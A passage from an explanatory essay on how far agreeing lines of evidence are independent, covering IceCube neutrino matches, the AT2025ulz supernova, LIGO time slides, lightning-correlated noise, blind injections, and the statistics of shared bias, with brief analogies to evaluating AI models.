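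In September 2024, IceCube replaced Millipede with two methods. One is an updated version of Millipede with a better model of how light travels through the ice. The other, used for most tracks that deposit less than 50 teraelectronvolts in the detector, relies only on the first photon's arrival time and the total number of photons at each sensor. This makes it less sensitive to errors in the ice model. The team tested both methods on 100 simulated alerts, repeating each simulation 100 times with different ice properties. The new 50 percent regions are about five times smaller than the old ones, and the 90 percent regions are about four times smaller.

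*IceCat-2* (Zegarelli, Franckowiak and colleagues, 2025) applied the new methods to 365 alerts going back to 2011. All three flares were well outside the new regions for their neutrinos. If the flares were the true sources and the regions were accurate, each flare would have a one in ten chance of falling outside its 90 percent region, and the chance of all three doing so would be about one in a thousand. That figure assumes that the new errors are independent, which might not be true if the ice model still has a fault. But two neutrinos that astronomers had linked with the galaxy NGC 7469 still fit it after the revision.

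The original chance estimates may still have been sound. They measure how often an unrelated flare would lie inside a region of a given size, and a misplaced region is no more likely to contain one than a well-placed region. A poor method of finding directions therefore doesn't explain why three flares matched, though luck might, or the freedom astronomers had in deciding which kinds of flare to count. The poor method does affect the odds of a common source, because the overlap formula from the previous section requires the neutrino's true range of likely directions. Each new match made chance look less likely but gave no protection against a fault in the method, which undermined all three matches together.

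Other evidence depended on the same matches. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Correlation between ZTF Tidal Disruption Events and IceCube High-energy Neutrinos*, compared 52 tidal disruption events with 143 alerts, using the alerts' old directions. They found a correlation of 2.46 sigma for the seven events with dust echoes, but most of it came from AT2019dsg and one other event. The correlation was therefore not independent evidence for AT2019dsg, and it loses much of its basis without that match.

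A much larger search followed in *Search for Neutrinos from Tidal Disruption Events with IceCube* (Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), which looked for neutrinos from 89 tidal disruption events. It used about 1.8 million tracks and 75,000 particle showers instead of a few hundred alerts, which made it sensitive to many lower-energy neutrinos that would never trigger an alert. No single event stood out, and neither did the combined signal from three events with jets pointing at the Earth (0.49 sigma) or from the other 86 (1.0 sigma). Abbasi and colleagues concluded that events with such jets produce at most 1.3 percent of IceCube's cosmic neutrinos, and the others at most 14.7 percent. Both limits assume that every event emits the same energy in neutrinos, and they depend on uncertain estimates of how common the events are.

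This search is weaker evidence about the three original matches than its size suggests. It included AT2019dsg, but its upper limit on that event was 2.5 times higher than current models predict, so it could not rule those models out. It left out the other two flares because they may not be tidal disruption events. AT2019fdr may be an unusually bright supernova, and AT2019aalc may be a flare from a black hole that was already active. The case against the three matches therefore rests mainly on the revised directions. As Rodrigues notes, tidal disruption events may still produce neutrinos.

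### A supernova in the search region

On 18 August 2025, software found a weak gravitational-wave candidate, S250818k, in data from LIGO, Virgo and the Japanese detector KAGRA. The automatic analysis gave a 71 percent probability that it was noise and 29 percent that two neutron stars had merged. Noise produces a candidate this strong about once every 170 days, but one as strong as GW170817 less than once in 80,000 years. If the signal was real, it was remarkable because at least one of the merging objects was probably lighter than the Sun.

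The final 90 percent region covered 949 square degrees, 34 times the area for GW170817. About 16 hours after the signal, a directed search by the Zwicky Transient Facility found a new point of light, AT2025ulz. Its galaxy is about 400 megaparsecs away, farther than the distance inferred from the signal but within two standard deviations of it, by Hall and colleagues' estimate. For a few days AT2025ulz looked like a kilonova, because it reddened and faded about as fast as the one from GW170817, although it was about 30 times more luminous.

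Hall and colleagues calculated an overlap of 8,000 to 16,000 in position and distance, compared with about a million for GW170817 and its gamma-ray burst. They warn that such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for a link. As with the flash from GW170817, the number also overstates the match because the search was directed.

The list of other candidates from Hall and colleagues gives a better idea of how strong the evidence from the matching distance was. Observers had reported 152 new points of light within the 99 percent region. Hall and colleagues had distances for the probable host galaxies of 73 of them, and 13, including AT2025ulz, had a convincing host at a distance compatible with the gravitational wave. If roughly one unrelated object in six passes this test, passing it has a likelihood ratio of at most about six. A finer comparison would probably not have strengthened the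 case for AT2025ulz, because it was the second most distant of the 13.

After about five days, AT2025ulz began to brighten again. Standard kilonova models cannot produce a second, brighter peak in visible light, but a type IIb supernova, the explosion of a massive star that has lost most of its outer hydrogen, often has two peaks. The shock of the explosion heats the thin layer that remains, which glows and fades within about a week. Radioactive nickel then powers the second peak. In their first few days, these supernovae are often mistaken for kilonovae.

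Franz, Subrayan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Kilonova Searches*, compared AT2025ulz with kilonovae and type IIb supernovae. Its colours matched those of type IIb supernovae throughout. A kilonova model fit the first six days well, with a sum of squared errors of 1.66, but the best fit to the whole light curve had a sum of 118.55. A spectrum taken 12 days after discovery showed hydrogen moving at about 15,600 kilometres per second, whereas the kilonova from GW170817 had shown none. An early radio detection had also seemed to suggest something unusual, but the radio emission was steady and came from the whole galaxy. Most teams concluded that AT2025ulz was an ordinary supernova.

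Mansi Kasliwal and colleagues proposed a more unusual explanation, a "superkilonova", in which the object was both a supernova and a kilonova. In this model, a massive star collapses and a dense disc forms around its core. Parts of the disc clump together into small neutron stars, which then merge inside the explosion. This single event would explain the early fading, the later supernova and the unusually light merging objects. Hall and colleagues found that the host galaxy was typical of those that host supernovae and those that host short gamma-ray bursts, so it does not help decide between the explanations.

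Franz and colleagues could not rule out the superkilonova but considered it much less likely. The model predicts several gravitational-wave signals, ending with a heavier merger hours or days after the first. The detectors picked up only one weak candidate signal, though they might have missed the others. A second type IIb supernova, SN 2025uso, had exploded in the same region at about the right time. Under the superkilonova model, it would be an equally good candidate for the source, but at most one of the two supernovae could be the source.

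The focus on AT2025ulz also drew attention away from other candidates. Franz and colleagues scored 121 objects in the 95 percent region by position, distance and light curve. At every stage, at least four others scored about as well as AT2025ulz. One or two faded roughly as a kilonova should, but they had only two to five public brightness measurements each, too few to identify them. If S250818k was a real merger, observers may have missed its light while they watched the supernova.

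### A blazar in flare

A blazar is a galaxy whose central black hole shoots a jet of matter almost straight at the Earth. On 22 September 2017, IceCube detected a neutrino of about 290 teraelectronvolts, IceCube-170922A, from the direction of the blazar TXS 0506+056. Telescopes found the blazar in a gamma-ray flare that lasted about half a year. The match has a significance of about 3 sigma, which means a chance of roughly one in 700 that it was a coincidence of this kind arising from background alone. After IceCube revised its directions, the blazar is still inside the 90 percent region for the neutrino's origin, but no longer inside the 50 percent region.

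IceCube then searched its older data at the same position and found an excess of neutrinos between September 2014 and March 2015, at 3.5 sigma. This result did not use the 2017 neutrino, so it looked like separate evidence for the same source. But the two results fit together poorly, because the flare was an important reason for linking the 2017 neutrino to the blazar, and the blazar was faint in gamma rays in 2014 and 2015. Later gamma-ray flares were not accompanied by neutrinos.

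The older excess has also weakened. Spiering describes a reanalysis, with improved directions and without two poorly located events, that raised the probability of a chance excess from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and halved the estimated strength of the signal. He cautions that smaller error regions are not necessarily more accurate, because faults in the ice model could still shift them.

The blazar's light also does little to show which account of its neutrinos is right. Rodrigues compares three models of TXS 0506+056 that all roughly reproduce its light, from X-rays to gamma rays. The models' highest neutrino energies differ by a factor of about 1,000, yet the 2017 neutrino is compatible with all three.

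If blazars produced many of IceCube's high-energy neutrinos, alerts should coincide with blazars more often than they would by chance. Zegarelli and colleagues tested this with the Fermi satellite's main catalogue of gamma-ray sources, many of which are blazars. Of the 365 alerts, 93 had at least one catalogued source inside the 90 percent region. When the team shuffled the alerts around the sky 1,000 times, the typical number was 89, a difference of less than half the normal random scatter. About one alert in four contains a gamma-ray source by chance, so the match with TXS 0506+056 would have meant very little without the flare.

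Some outside groups have reported correlations between blazars and IceCube's public data, one claiming a chance probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁹. IceCube's own searches, including one that compared 275 alerts with 2,089 blazars, have found no significant correlation. The match with TXS 0506+056 could still be real. IceCube records only 10 to 15 cosmic neutrinos a year at these energies, and Fermi has detected thousands of blazars, so even a genuine source might never produce a second alert.

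### NGC 1068 and the correction for many searches

The evidence for the galaxy NGC 1068 is stronger, with 79 neutrinos above background in the analysis that established it. Its significance depends heavily on how many places the searchers examined. Suppose that background alone has a probability *p*₁ of producing an excess at least as large as the observed one in a given place. The chance of at least one such excess in *N* independent places is

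*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*N* ≈ *N* × *p*₁,

where the approximation holds if the result is small. In one IceCube search of 167 candidate sources, NGC 1068 had a *p*₁ of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or 4.7 sigma. Multiplying by 167 gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 3.5 sigma. A scan of half the sky is more costly still. Spiering estimates that it covers about 10,000 independent positions, enough to reduce a result of 5 sigma to 3.

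Astronomers can avoid much of this penalty by listing a few promising objects in advance. In the analysis that first made the case for NGC 1068, searching a list of 110 objects gave a significance of 4.2 sigma, or a chance of one in 75,000. A scan of the full sky gave only 2.0 sigma, or about one in 44. The 4.2 sigma figure is valid only if the data did not influence the list. IceCube had added NGC 1068 shortly before the analysis. Spiering thinks the addition was probably harmless because earlier data had shown no noticeable excess there.

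Searchers can vary the assumed errors in direction as well as the number of places they search. Spiering describes a group that compared 56 neutrinos with 3,412 galaxies with bright radio cores. Using IceCube's stated errors, the group found no correlation. It then enlarged the errors by different amounts and found the strongest correlation at an extra 0.45 degrees, with a chance probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Correcting for the number of values tried raised that probability to 2 × 10⁻³. IceCube repeated the test with slightly different samples and found a much smaller effect.

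Correcting for multiple attempts is harder when several searches use the same data with different catalogues, because nobody can say exactly how many attempts to count. An AI evaluator who trained a hundred internal probes and reported only the best one would face the same problem.

With 13.1 years of data, NGC 1068 stands at 4.0 sigma and remains the strongest source on the list of 110, but its gamma rays add almost nothing to the evidence that it emits neutrinos. X-rays near the black hole probably destroy the gamma rays produced with the neutrinos, so those that Fermi detects must come from a larger region, perhaps the zone of intense star formation around the nucleus. Rodrigues describes the neutrinos and these gamma rays as "effectively independent messengers". Their errors may well be independent, but the two signals come from different parts of the galaxy, so neither can check the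 other.

A useful check needs radiation from the same region as the neutrinos. Lower-energy gamma rays might provide one, but current instruments can barely detect them. X-rays are easier to observe, and models of NGC 1068 imply that other galaxies with X-ray-bright cores should also emit neutrinos. IceCube tested this on 47 such galaxies, none of them on the earlier list, and found an excess of 3.3 sigma from a group of 11, with NGC 1068 left out. This is better evidence than another look at NGC 1068 would be, because the prediction concerned new objects. But Spiering treats any result below 4 sigma as an "indication" at best, and the three tidal disruption matches had once reached 3.6 sigma.

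## How do astronomers check that their detectors are independent?

The estimate that noise would produce a signal like GW170817 less than once in 80,000 years assumes that noise in one LIGO detector is unrelated to noise in the other. If the noise is related, both detectors can record the same false signal, much as one faulty algorithm undermined three neutrino matches at once. Physicists' usual method of calculating a false-alarm rate cannot reveal shared noise because it assumes independence, but they have several other ways of looking for it.

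### Time slides

The obvious way to measure a false-alarm rate is to switch off the signal and count what the detectors still report. Nobody can switch off gravitational waves or shield a detector from them. But a wave reaches every detector on Earth within a few hundredths of a second, so physicists can remove its effect by comparing data that two detectors recorded at different times. They call this a time slide. In outline, following *Data analysis challenges in transient gravitational-wave astronomy* (2012), it works like this:

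1. Shift one detector's data by much more than the travel time of a wave between detectors (about 30 milliseconds), and by more than the few seconds over which a disturbance in the detector can last.
2. Run the search again. A real wave no longer lines up with itself, so the coincidences that remain should be accidents.
3. Repeat with many different shifts.
4. Count the accidents that are at least as loud as the candidate, and divide by the total length of shifted data. The result is the false-alarm rate.

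Suppose that two detectors run together for 100 days and that each records a glitch, a short burst of noise, once an hour on average. The search accepts two glitches as a match if they occur within 15 milliseconds of each other, which leaves a window of 0.03 seconds around each one. Each detector records 2,400 glitches in 8,640,000 seconds, so the expected number of accidental matches is

2,400 × 2,400 × 0.03 / 8,640,000 = 0.02.

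A thousand slides would therefore produce about 20 accidental matches in 100,000 days of shifted data. If two of them are as loud as the candidate, noise produces such an event about once in 137 years, and the chance of getting one in the original 100 days is 0.2 percent. Real glitches vary in loudness and come in clusters, so physicists slide the data instead of relying on a formula.

Adding more time slides helps only up to a point, because every slide reuses the same glitches. *On the background estimation by time slides* (2009) shows that the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate levels off at a value that depends on how often each detector has glitches and how wide the matching window is.

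### Two detectors in one building

If a fault in a shared power supply jolts both detectors at the same instant ten times in the 100 days, the real data contain ten false matches. After a shift of five seconds, the jolts in the two detectors no longer line up, so the slides still give an estimate of about 0.02 false matches, which is too low by a factor of about 500. Sliding removes the shared noise for the same reason that it removes gravitational waves. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) states that the slides represent the background only if noise in the detectors is uncorrelated. Shuffling the scores from two AI tests among different models would hide a shared error in the same way.

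Two of LIGO's early detectors were clearly not independent. Both were at the Hanford site, one with four-kilometre arms and the other with two-kilometre arms. They shared a vacuum enclosure, and some of their main optical parts stood close together, so a single disturbance could reach both. Goggin (2008) warned in *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns* that time slides underestimate the number of false coincidences for this pair.

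Newer methods do not necessarily avoid the problem. *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) searched the old LIGO data again with software that needs no time slides. The software builds a statistical model of each detector's noise and draws artificial events from that model. But the model also treats noise in different detectors as independent, so the search left out the smaller Hanford detector.

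Shared noise does the most damage to searches for the gravitational-wave background, a faint, continuous mixture of waves from countless distant sources. In a single detector, this background looks like ordinary noise. Christensen (2018), in *Stochastic Gravitational Wave Backgrounds*, explains how physicists try to detect it with two. Each detector's output is the sum of the background *h* and the detector's own noise, *n*₁ or *n*₂. Multiplying the outputs together and averaging over a long time gives

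average of (*h* + *n*₁)(*h* + *n*₂) ≈ average of *h*² + average of *n*₁*n*₂.

The products of the background and each detector's noise average to zero because the background is unrelated to the noise. The product of the two detectors' noises also averages to zero if those noises are unrelated, leaving only the background. If the noises have a common cause, their product does not average to zero and can look like a background.

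Two detectors at one site suit a search for stochastic gravitational waves because a wave from any direction moves both at the same time. Aasi, Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for stochastic gravitational waves*, used the two LIGO detectors at Hanford this way, but shared noise made the data below 460 hertz (cycles per second) unusable for the search. LIGO now has only one detector at each site.

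More data would not have solved the problem. Thrane, Christensen and Schofield (2013) point out in *Correlated magnetic noise in global networks of gravitational-wave interferometers* that random error shrinks with the square root of the observing time, while the error from shared noise stays the same. Four times as much data would halve the random error and so make a false background look twice as significant.

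### Lightning around the world

Placing detectors far apart keeps a local disturbance from affecting them all, but they can still share a source of error. Similar electronic parts at the two LIGO sites, 3,000 kilometres apart, once produced matching sets of tones at one-hertz intervals. Engineers can find and remove a fault like that, but errors caused by lightning are harder to deal with.

About 100 lightning strokes a second send radio waves into the space between the ground and the ionosphere, an electrically conducting layer of the upper atmosphere. Waves with lengths comparable to the Earth's circumference reinforce themselves as they travel round it. This produces magnetic fluctuations called Schumann resonances, the strongest of which are near 8, 14 and 20 hertz. They push on the magnets that position a detector's mirrors, and they disturb cables and electronics.

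Thrane and colleagues compared magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, at the two LIGO sites and at Virgo, more than 8,000 kilometres from either. The first three resonances were correlated across all three observatories. When the team shifted one record by ten seconds, the broad peaks in the correlation disappeared, as expected if the instruments had recorded the same fluctuations at the same time. Some steady tones from electronics remained, because a steady tone stays correlated with a time-shifted copy of itself.

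The time shift was a useful test here because magnetometers barely respond to gravitational waves. In data from the main detectors, a correlation that vanished after a shift could have come from either lightning or a gravitational-wave background.

Searches for the gravitational-wave background are the most vulnerable to correlated magnetic noise because they add up weak correlations between detectors over months. Thrane and colleagues estimated that this noise was too weak to matter in the first generation of LIGO but could severely affect its more sensitive successor. In *Correlated 1-1000 Hz magnetic field fluctuations from lightning over earth-scale distances*, Janssens, Ball and colleagues (2022) found no contamination in the 2019-2020 observing run, but they expect a real risk, mainly below about 50 hertz, once LIGO and Virgo reach the sensitivity planned for later this decade.

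Lightning has little effect on searches for short signals such as GW170817. *Schumann resonance transients and the search for gravitational waves* (Silagadze, 2017) reports that the magnetic field from even a strong distant stroke is usually about a picotesla (a trillionth of a tesla), which is too weak to produce a strong signal. Merger searches also compare the data with a predicted waveform that rises in pitch, which lightning is unlikely to match.

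Some disturbances can reach detectors that are far apart. On 12 December 2009, magnetometers at Virgo and both LIGO sites recorded a gigantic jet, a discharge from a cloud up to the ionosphere, near Corsica. It left a visible signal in Virgo's gravitational-wave data, but no reliable one in LIGO's. Only a handful of such jets occur each year. Magnetometers in Poland and Colorado also recorded about two strong coincident pulses a day, which might move LIGO's mirrors about as much as the first gravitational wave did. Silagadze still considers it highly unlikely that such a pulse would be mistaken for a real signal.

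The next generation of detectors may lose some of this protection. They should be able to follow a pair of neutron stars for about 1,000 seconds before the merger, much longer than current detectors can. Janssens and colleagues expect more than 160 lightning pulses to overlap with a typical signal of that length if the new detectors respond to magnetic fields as strongly as LIGO does.

### Separate sensors

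To tell a disturbance from a gravitational wave, physicists need sensors that respond to the disturbance but not the wave. The observatories have seismometers, microphones, radio receivers and magnetometers for this purpose. Before the 2019 run, LIGO and Virgo added more sensitive magnetometers a few hundred metres from their buildings, away from local electrical noise.

Janssens and colleagues used these instruments to test whether lightning caused the magnetic correlation between the LIGO sites. In one week of September 2019, they found 314,928 magnetic pulses that reached both sites and matched 268,971 of them to strokes in a worldwide lightning database. They used time slides again to estimate that about one in 1,200 of the matches was accidental.

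They then deleted the moments when lightning had struck, and the correlation fell. Deleting the same number of moments at random made little difference, which is good evidence that lightning caused the correlation and that the drop did not come simply from having less data. But this is a poor remedy. Removing every recorded stroke within 10,000 kilometres cut the correlation by more than a factor of ten, but it also discarded 71 percent of the observing time.

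Less wasteful options are to shield the detectors, use fewer magnets, or compare arrival times at the two LIGO sites. A gravitational wave takes at most about 10 milliseconds to pass from one site to the other. Magnetic pulses from lightning travel more slowly than light, and Silagadze calculates that those from the main lightning regions of the Americas arrive 11 to 13 milliseconds apart. Pulses from Africa arrive 5 to 7 milliseconds apart, however, so timing alone would not exclude them.

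A more general approach is to predict the contamination. Physicists measure the magnetic field at each site and multiply it by the detector's known response to such fields to calculate how large a false background it would produce. They can also try to subtract the disturbance from the data. Until recently, they had tested these methods only on simulated data or on magnetometer records used in place of data from a contaminated detector.

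### The same noise at both sites

*Coherent injection of magnetic noise and its impact on gravitational-wave searches* (Janssens, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) reports an injection test, in which experimenters introduce a known signal or disturbance to see how the detectors respond. On 20 December 2023, the researchers used large wire coils to deliberately produce the same magnetic noise at both LIGO sites for about 45 minutes. The noise imitated the Schumann resonances between 20 and 40 hertz but was about 10,000 times stronger. They compared the results with data from quiet periods before and after.

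The magnetometers at the two sites recorded almost perfectly matching fluctuations, and the gravitational-wave data were also correlated. The team then ran the standard search for a gravitational-wave background. The search's main result is a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the estimated strength of the background divided by the uncertainty in that estimate. Physicists usually require a value of 5 to claim a detection.

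| Assumed shape of the background | Without injected noise | With injected noise |
|---|---|---|
| Flat across frequencies | 0.89 | 11.26 |
| Falling steeply with frequency, as the injected noise did | 1.67 | 176.57 |

When the team shifted one detector's data in time, a check called a time slide, the search found nothing. A physicist who relied on time slides would have concluded that noise could not produce such a result, although noise had produced all of it. The slope would have been a warning, since no known source of gravitational waves should produce one so steep.

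The usual method somewhat overestimated the false background. One likely reason is that physicists had measured how strongly each detector responds to a magnetic field, but not how far the response lags behind it. The lags differed between the sites, so the two responses were partly out of step and the correlation was weaker than predicted. Overestimating the false background is fairly safe, because it makes physicists too cautious about claiming a detection.

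The team's subtraction, which used one magnetometer at each site, removed the visible correlation between the detectors but worked less well than it first seemed to. When they ran the background search on the cleaned data, it returned a ratio of −7.32 for the steep shape and 3.45 for one that rose with frequency. Values that far from zero should be rare if only ordinary noise remains, and physicists would normally treat anything above 3 as strong evidence of a possible signal. The correction had apparently altered the data in ways the team could not fully explain. The extreme strength of the injected noise may be the cause, so they recommend a test with weaker noise over a longer period.

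### The false signal of 2010

LIGO and Virgo have also tested their analysts with blind injections, in which a few people secretly add a false signal to the data and everyone else has to decide what it is. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes two early examples in LIGO data, one imitating a short burst of waves and the other a merging pair of objects. The best-documented blind injection came on 16 September 2010, when the organisers moved the mirrors of the LIGO and Virgo detectors in the pattern that a merger would produce.

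*Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports a strong candidate in both LIGO detectors. Virgo registered nothing above its threshold, which was reasonable because it was about a quarter as sensitive. The candidate was louder than every comparable coincidence in 100 time slides, but from those slides the analysts could conclude only that noise would imitate it less than once in 23 years.

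The analysts therefore took four months of data and tried every possible shift in steps of five seconds, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years. They found five coincidences at least as loud as the candidate. In all five, the planted signal at Hanford had lined up with an unrelated glitch at Livingston. When they removed eight seconds of data around the candidate, no coincidence was as loud.

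The analysts kept the five in their estimate because leaving them out would have meant assuming that the candidate was a real signal, which was what they were trying to find out. Five in 200,000 years is one in 40,000 years. They had searched six categories of event, so they divided the 40,000 years by six to get a false-alarm rate of about one in 7,000 years. They also checked for instrumental and environmental causes and found none. The organisers revealed that the signal was false only after the analysts had finished.

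The test showed that the analysts could find a signal and assess it properly without knowing the answer. But one success is weak evidence of how often they would succeed. At 95 percent confidence, it is compatible with a procedure that finds only one such signal in 20. Physicists measure the success rate by adding many simulated signals to the data, usually in software and without secrecy.

The false-alarm rate was correct, since independent noise would almost never have produced this event. The detectors agreed because the same people had moved the mirrors at both sites, and no number of time slides could have revealed that.

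An injection can mislead people years later if nobody lists it. In a new search of old data, Fong and colleagues found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars on 5 June 2007, eight years before the first confirmed detection of a gravitational wave. Only the Livingston detector had been running, so earlier software, which required two detectors, had never examined the data. The new software estimated that noise would produce such a strong event less than once in a billion years. No public or internal list included an injection within four hours of the event. The team finally found, in a record of the signals sent to the detector's mirrors, that someone had injected a false merger through a channel used for blind tests.

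## How much is agreement worth when channels are only partly independent?

The injected merger of 2010 was a single fault that affected both LIGO detectors at once, while ordinary glitches at the two sites are almost unrelated. Most pairs of channels fall in between, sharing some sources of error but not others. Even a small amount of shared error can remove most of the value of their agreement, and adding more channels with the same error does little to restore it.

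### What independence means

Data support a claim only if certain other things, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions, are true. For example, a neutrino's direction is evidence about a blazar only if physicists have correctly modelled how light travels through the ice. For Elder, a line of evidence is the data plus the auxiliary assumptions that connect them to the claim, including assumptions about the source, the signal's journey and the detector. Two lines of evidence are independent to the extent that they rest on different auxiliary assumptions.

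An overlap matters only if it could plausibly cause an error. An optical telescope and an X-ray telescope both rely on the theory of how light crosses empty space, but nobody seriously expects that theory to fail. The three tidal disruption matches all relied on the same algorithm, which was much more likely to fail.

Using different instruments does not guarantee independent errors. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes how biologists in the 1950s and 1960s discovered "mesosomes", apparent structures inside bacteria. Biologists saw them with electron and light microscopes, after several chemical treatments, and even in living cells. Biochemists purified mesosomes and spent years trying to work out their function. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created them. The observations shared this step even though the microscopes differed.

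Even similar instruments can have largely independent errors. The two LIGO detectors are near copies of each other, which Elder describes as a deliberate choice. Physicists gave up some information about the waves to be more confident that they had detected any. The detectors check each other well because most of their glitches have local causes.

That check works for the claim that a signal is real, but not for every claim about the signal. Physicists calculate the masses of merging objects by comparing both detectors' data with waveforms derived from the same theory. An error in the waveforms would affect both results, however far apart the detectors were, so the same channels can be independent for one claim but not for another.

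A shared assumption weakens the evidence but does not make the conclusion false. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that a substance able to transform one type of bacterium into another was DNA. Critics reasonably objected that all six relied on the same purification method, and that the chemical tests of the time could have missed up to 5 percent protein in the substance, but it did turn out to be DNA.

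### Two positives and a shared bias

A simple example shows how much an overlap can cost. Suppose that a channel reports a positive result for 80 percent of true claims and for 5 percent of false ones. One positive then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If two such channels have independent errors and both report a positive, the ratio is

(0.80 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 256.

Now suppose that 3 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared bias. For 3 percent of false claims, one common cause makes both channels report a positive. For the other 97 percent, each channel errs by itself at some rate *q*. Its total error rate must still be 5 percent, so

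0.03 + 0.97 × *q* = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 0.0206.

The probability that both channels support a false claim is 0.03 + 0.97 × *q*², or about 0.0304. The likelihood ratio for two positives falls to 0.64 / 0.0304, or about 21. The second channel therefore multiplies the strength of the evidence by 1.3, instead of the 16 it would if the channels were independent.

If the claim started with a 1 percent probability, one positive result raises it to 14 percent. Two independent positives raise it to 72 percent, but two with the shared bias raise it to only about 18 percent.

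For *n* channels that all report a positive, the ratio is

0.8^*n* / (0.03 + 0.97 × *q*^*n*).

The bottom of this fraction never falls below 0.03, and the top is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. However many channels agree, the ratio stays below 1 / 0.03, or about 33. A claim that starts with a probability of 1 percent can therefore never rise above about 25 percent.

The limit depends on how much of the error the channels share:

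| Part of the 5-point error rate that is shared | Ratio for two positives | Ratio for three positives | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 4,096 | None |
| 0.1 points | 188 | 458 | 1,000 |
| 1 point | 55 | 51 | 100 |
| 3 points | 21 | 17 | 33 |
| All 5 points | 13 | 10 | 20 |

With three channels, a shared fault that affects one false claim in a thousand removes almost nine-tenths of the evidence their agreement provides. Such a fault would be hard to notice in a trial on a few hundred false claims.

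In the lower rows, a third positive weakens the evidence because the calculation assumes that the channels detect a true claim independently. All three would detect a true claim only 51 percent of the time, but the shared bias produces three positives whenever it is present. Perfect agreement becomes suspicious when there are enough channels that a true claim should have produced an occasional miss. With the 3-point bias, sixteen positives out of sixteen would count slightly against the claim.

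### When the claim is true

Detections may not be independent in practice, because some true claims are easier to detect than others. If each of two channels detects 80 percent of true claims, the share that both detect could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent. The ratio for two positives with the 3-point bias would lie between about 20 and 26. Assuming that detections are independent matters much less here than the assumption about shared errors, because each channel detects most true claims.

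Dependence between pieces of evidence can matter a great deal when the evidence is weaker. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder with many suspects, half of whom come from La Jolla in California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood; for the others, both figures are 40 percent. Each clue therefore favours La Jolla by 1.5 to 1, and multiplying the two ratios would give 2.25 to 1. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 percent of the others. Together, the clues favour a murderer from elsewhere by 2 to 1, although the tests on hair and blood have nothing in common.

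Stegenga and Menon show that multiplying likelihood ratios is safe if the results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. They add that researchers can seldom know that both conditions hold.

A negative result can help to distinguish a true claim from a shared bias. Suppose that two of three channels report a positive and the third a negative. If their errors were independent, the ratio would be 54, compared with 4,096 for three positives. With the 3-point bias, the ratio would be about 317, compared with 17 for three positives, because the bias would have produced a positive from the third channel too. The last two figures depend on the bias misleading every channel every time. If it misled each channel only 90 percent of the time, while still accounting for 3 of the 5 points, the ratio would be 41 with the negative and 21 with three positives.

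### The effective number of measurements

Many channels report a number instead of a positive or negative. Suppose that *n* measurements of the same quantity each have an error with variance σ², and that every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = (σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

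Independent measurements would have a variance of σ² / *n*. The correlated ones are therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent measurements:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If five tests each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their effective number is 1.7, meaning that averaging them reduces error as much as averaging 1.7 independent tests would. Their average has a typical error of 7.7 points, compared with 4.5 for five independent tests. A hundred such tests have an effective number of 1.98, and adding more can never raise it to 2. The limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even with a correlation of 0.1, a hundred tests are equivalent to only about nine independent ones.

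This is not visible in the measurements themselves, because a shared error shifts them all together and leaves the differences between them unchanged. As the correlation rises, the results agree more closely while their average becomes less accurate. Someone who used the scatter of the five test results to estimate the error in their average would expect it to be about 3.2 points, less than half the true figure.

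The effective number applies to averages and can mislead when used to combine likelihood ratios. In the example with the 3-point bias, the two channels' errors on false claims have a correlation of 0.59, which gives an effective number of 1.26. Raising 16 to the power of 1.26 gives about 33, but the correct ratio is 21. For a very large number of channels, the same calculation gives about 110, more than three times the ceiling.

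### Campbell and Fiske's grid

Researchers can measure the correlation between errors directly only in cases where they already know the right answer. Psychologists who measure traits such as anxiety rarely have such cases. Donald Campbell wrote that they had "only other invalid measures against which to validate our tests". In 1959, he and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check imperfect measures against one another. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, counts it among the methods scientists use to separate real properties from artefacts of measurement.

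Researchers measure several traits in the same subjects, each by several methods, and arrange the correlations between all the scores in a grid. Measures of the same trait should agree even if the methods differ, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. Measures of different traits should agree less, even if they use the same method, which is discriminant validity. If different traits measured by the same method correlate more strongly than the same trait measured by different methods, the scores reflect the method more than the trait.

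The same grid could be used with AI models as the subjects. Suppose that evaluators test many models on coding and biology, using a multiple-choice exam and a set of practical tasks for each. The correlations below are invented to show two possible outcomes:

| Pair of tests | Scores follow the skill | Scores follow the method |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: exam and practical tasks | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Biology: exam and practical tasks | 0.65 | 0.30 |
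| Exams: coding and biology | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Practical tasks: coding and biology | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Different skill and different method | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the right-hand column, a model that does well on the coding exam tends to do well on the biology exam, but often not on practical coding. The exams may mostly measure skill at taking exams. Someone who saw only the two exam scores might take their agreement as evidence of broad ability.

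The grid can miss a shared bias. If the same fault added ten points to every score, none of the correlations would change. If the answers to both coding tests had leaked to some models but not others, the two tests would agree more closely, and the grid would seem to confirm that they measured coding skill. The grid is also hard to interpret when the traits are related. Models with high general ability might do well on everything, so high correlations across the grid could come from either ability or a common fault. Evaluators also need many models, since a true correlation of 0.3 could easily appear as zero in a sample of ten.

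### Robust results and hidden assumptions

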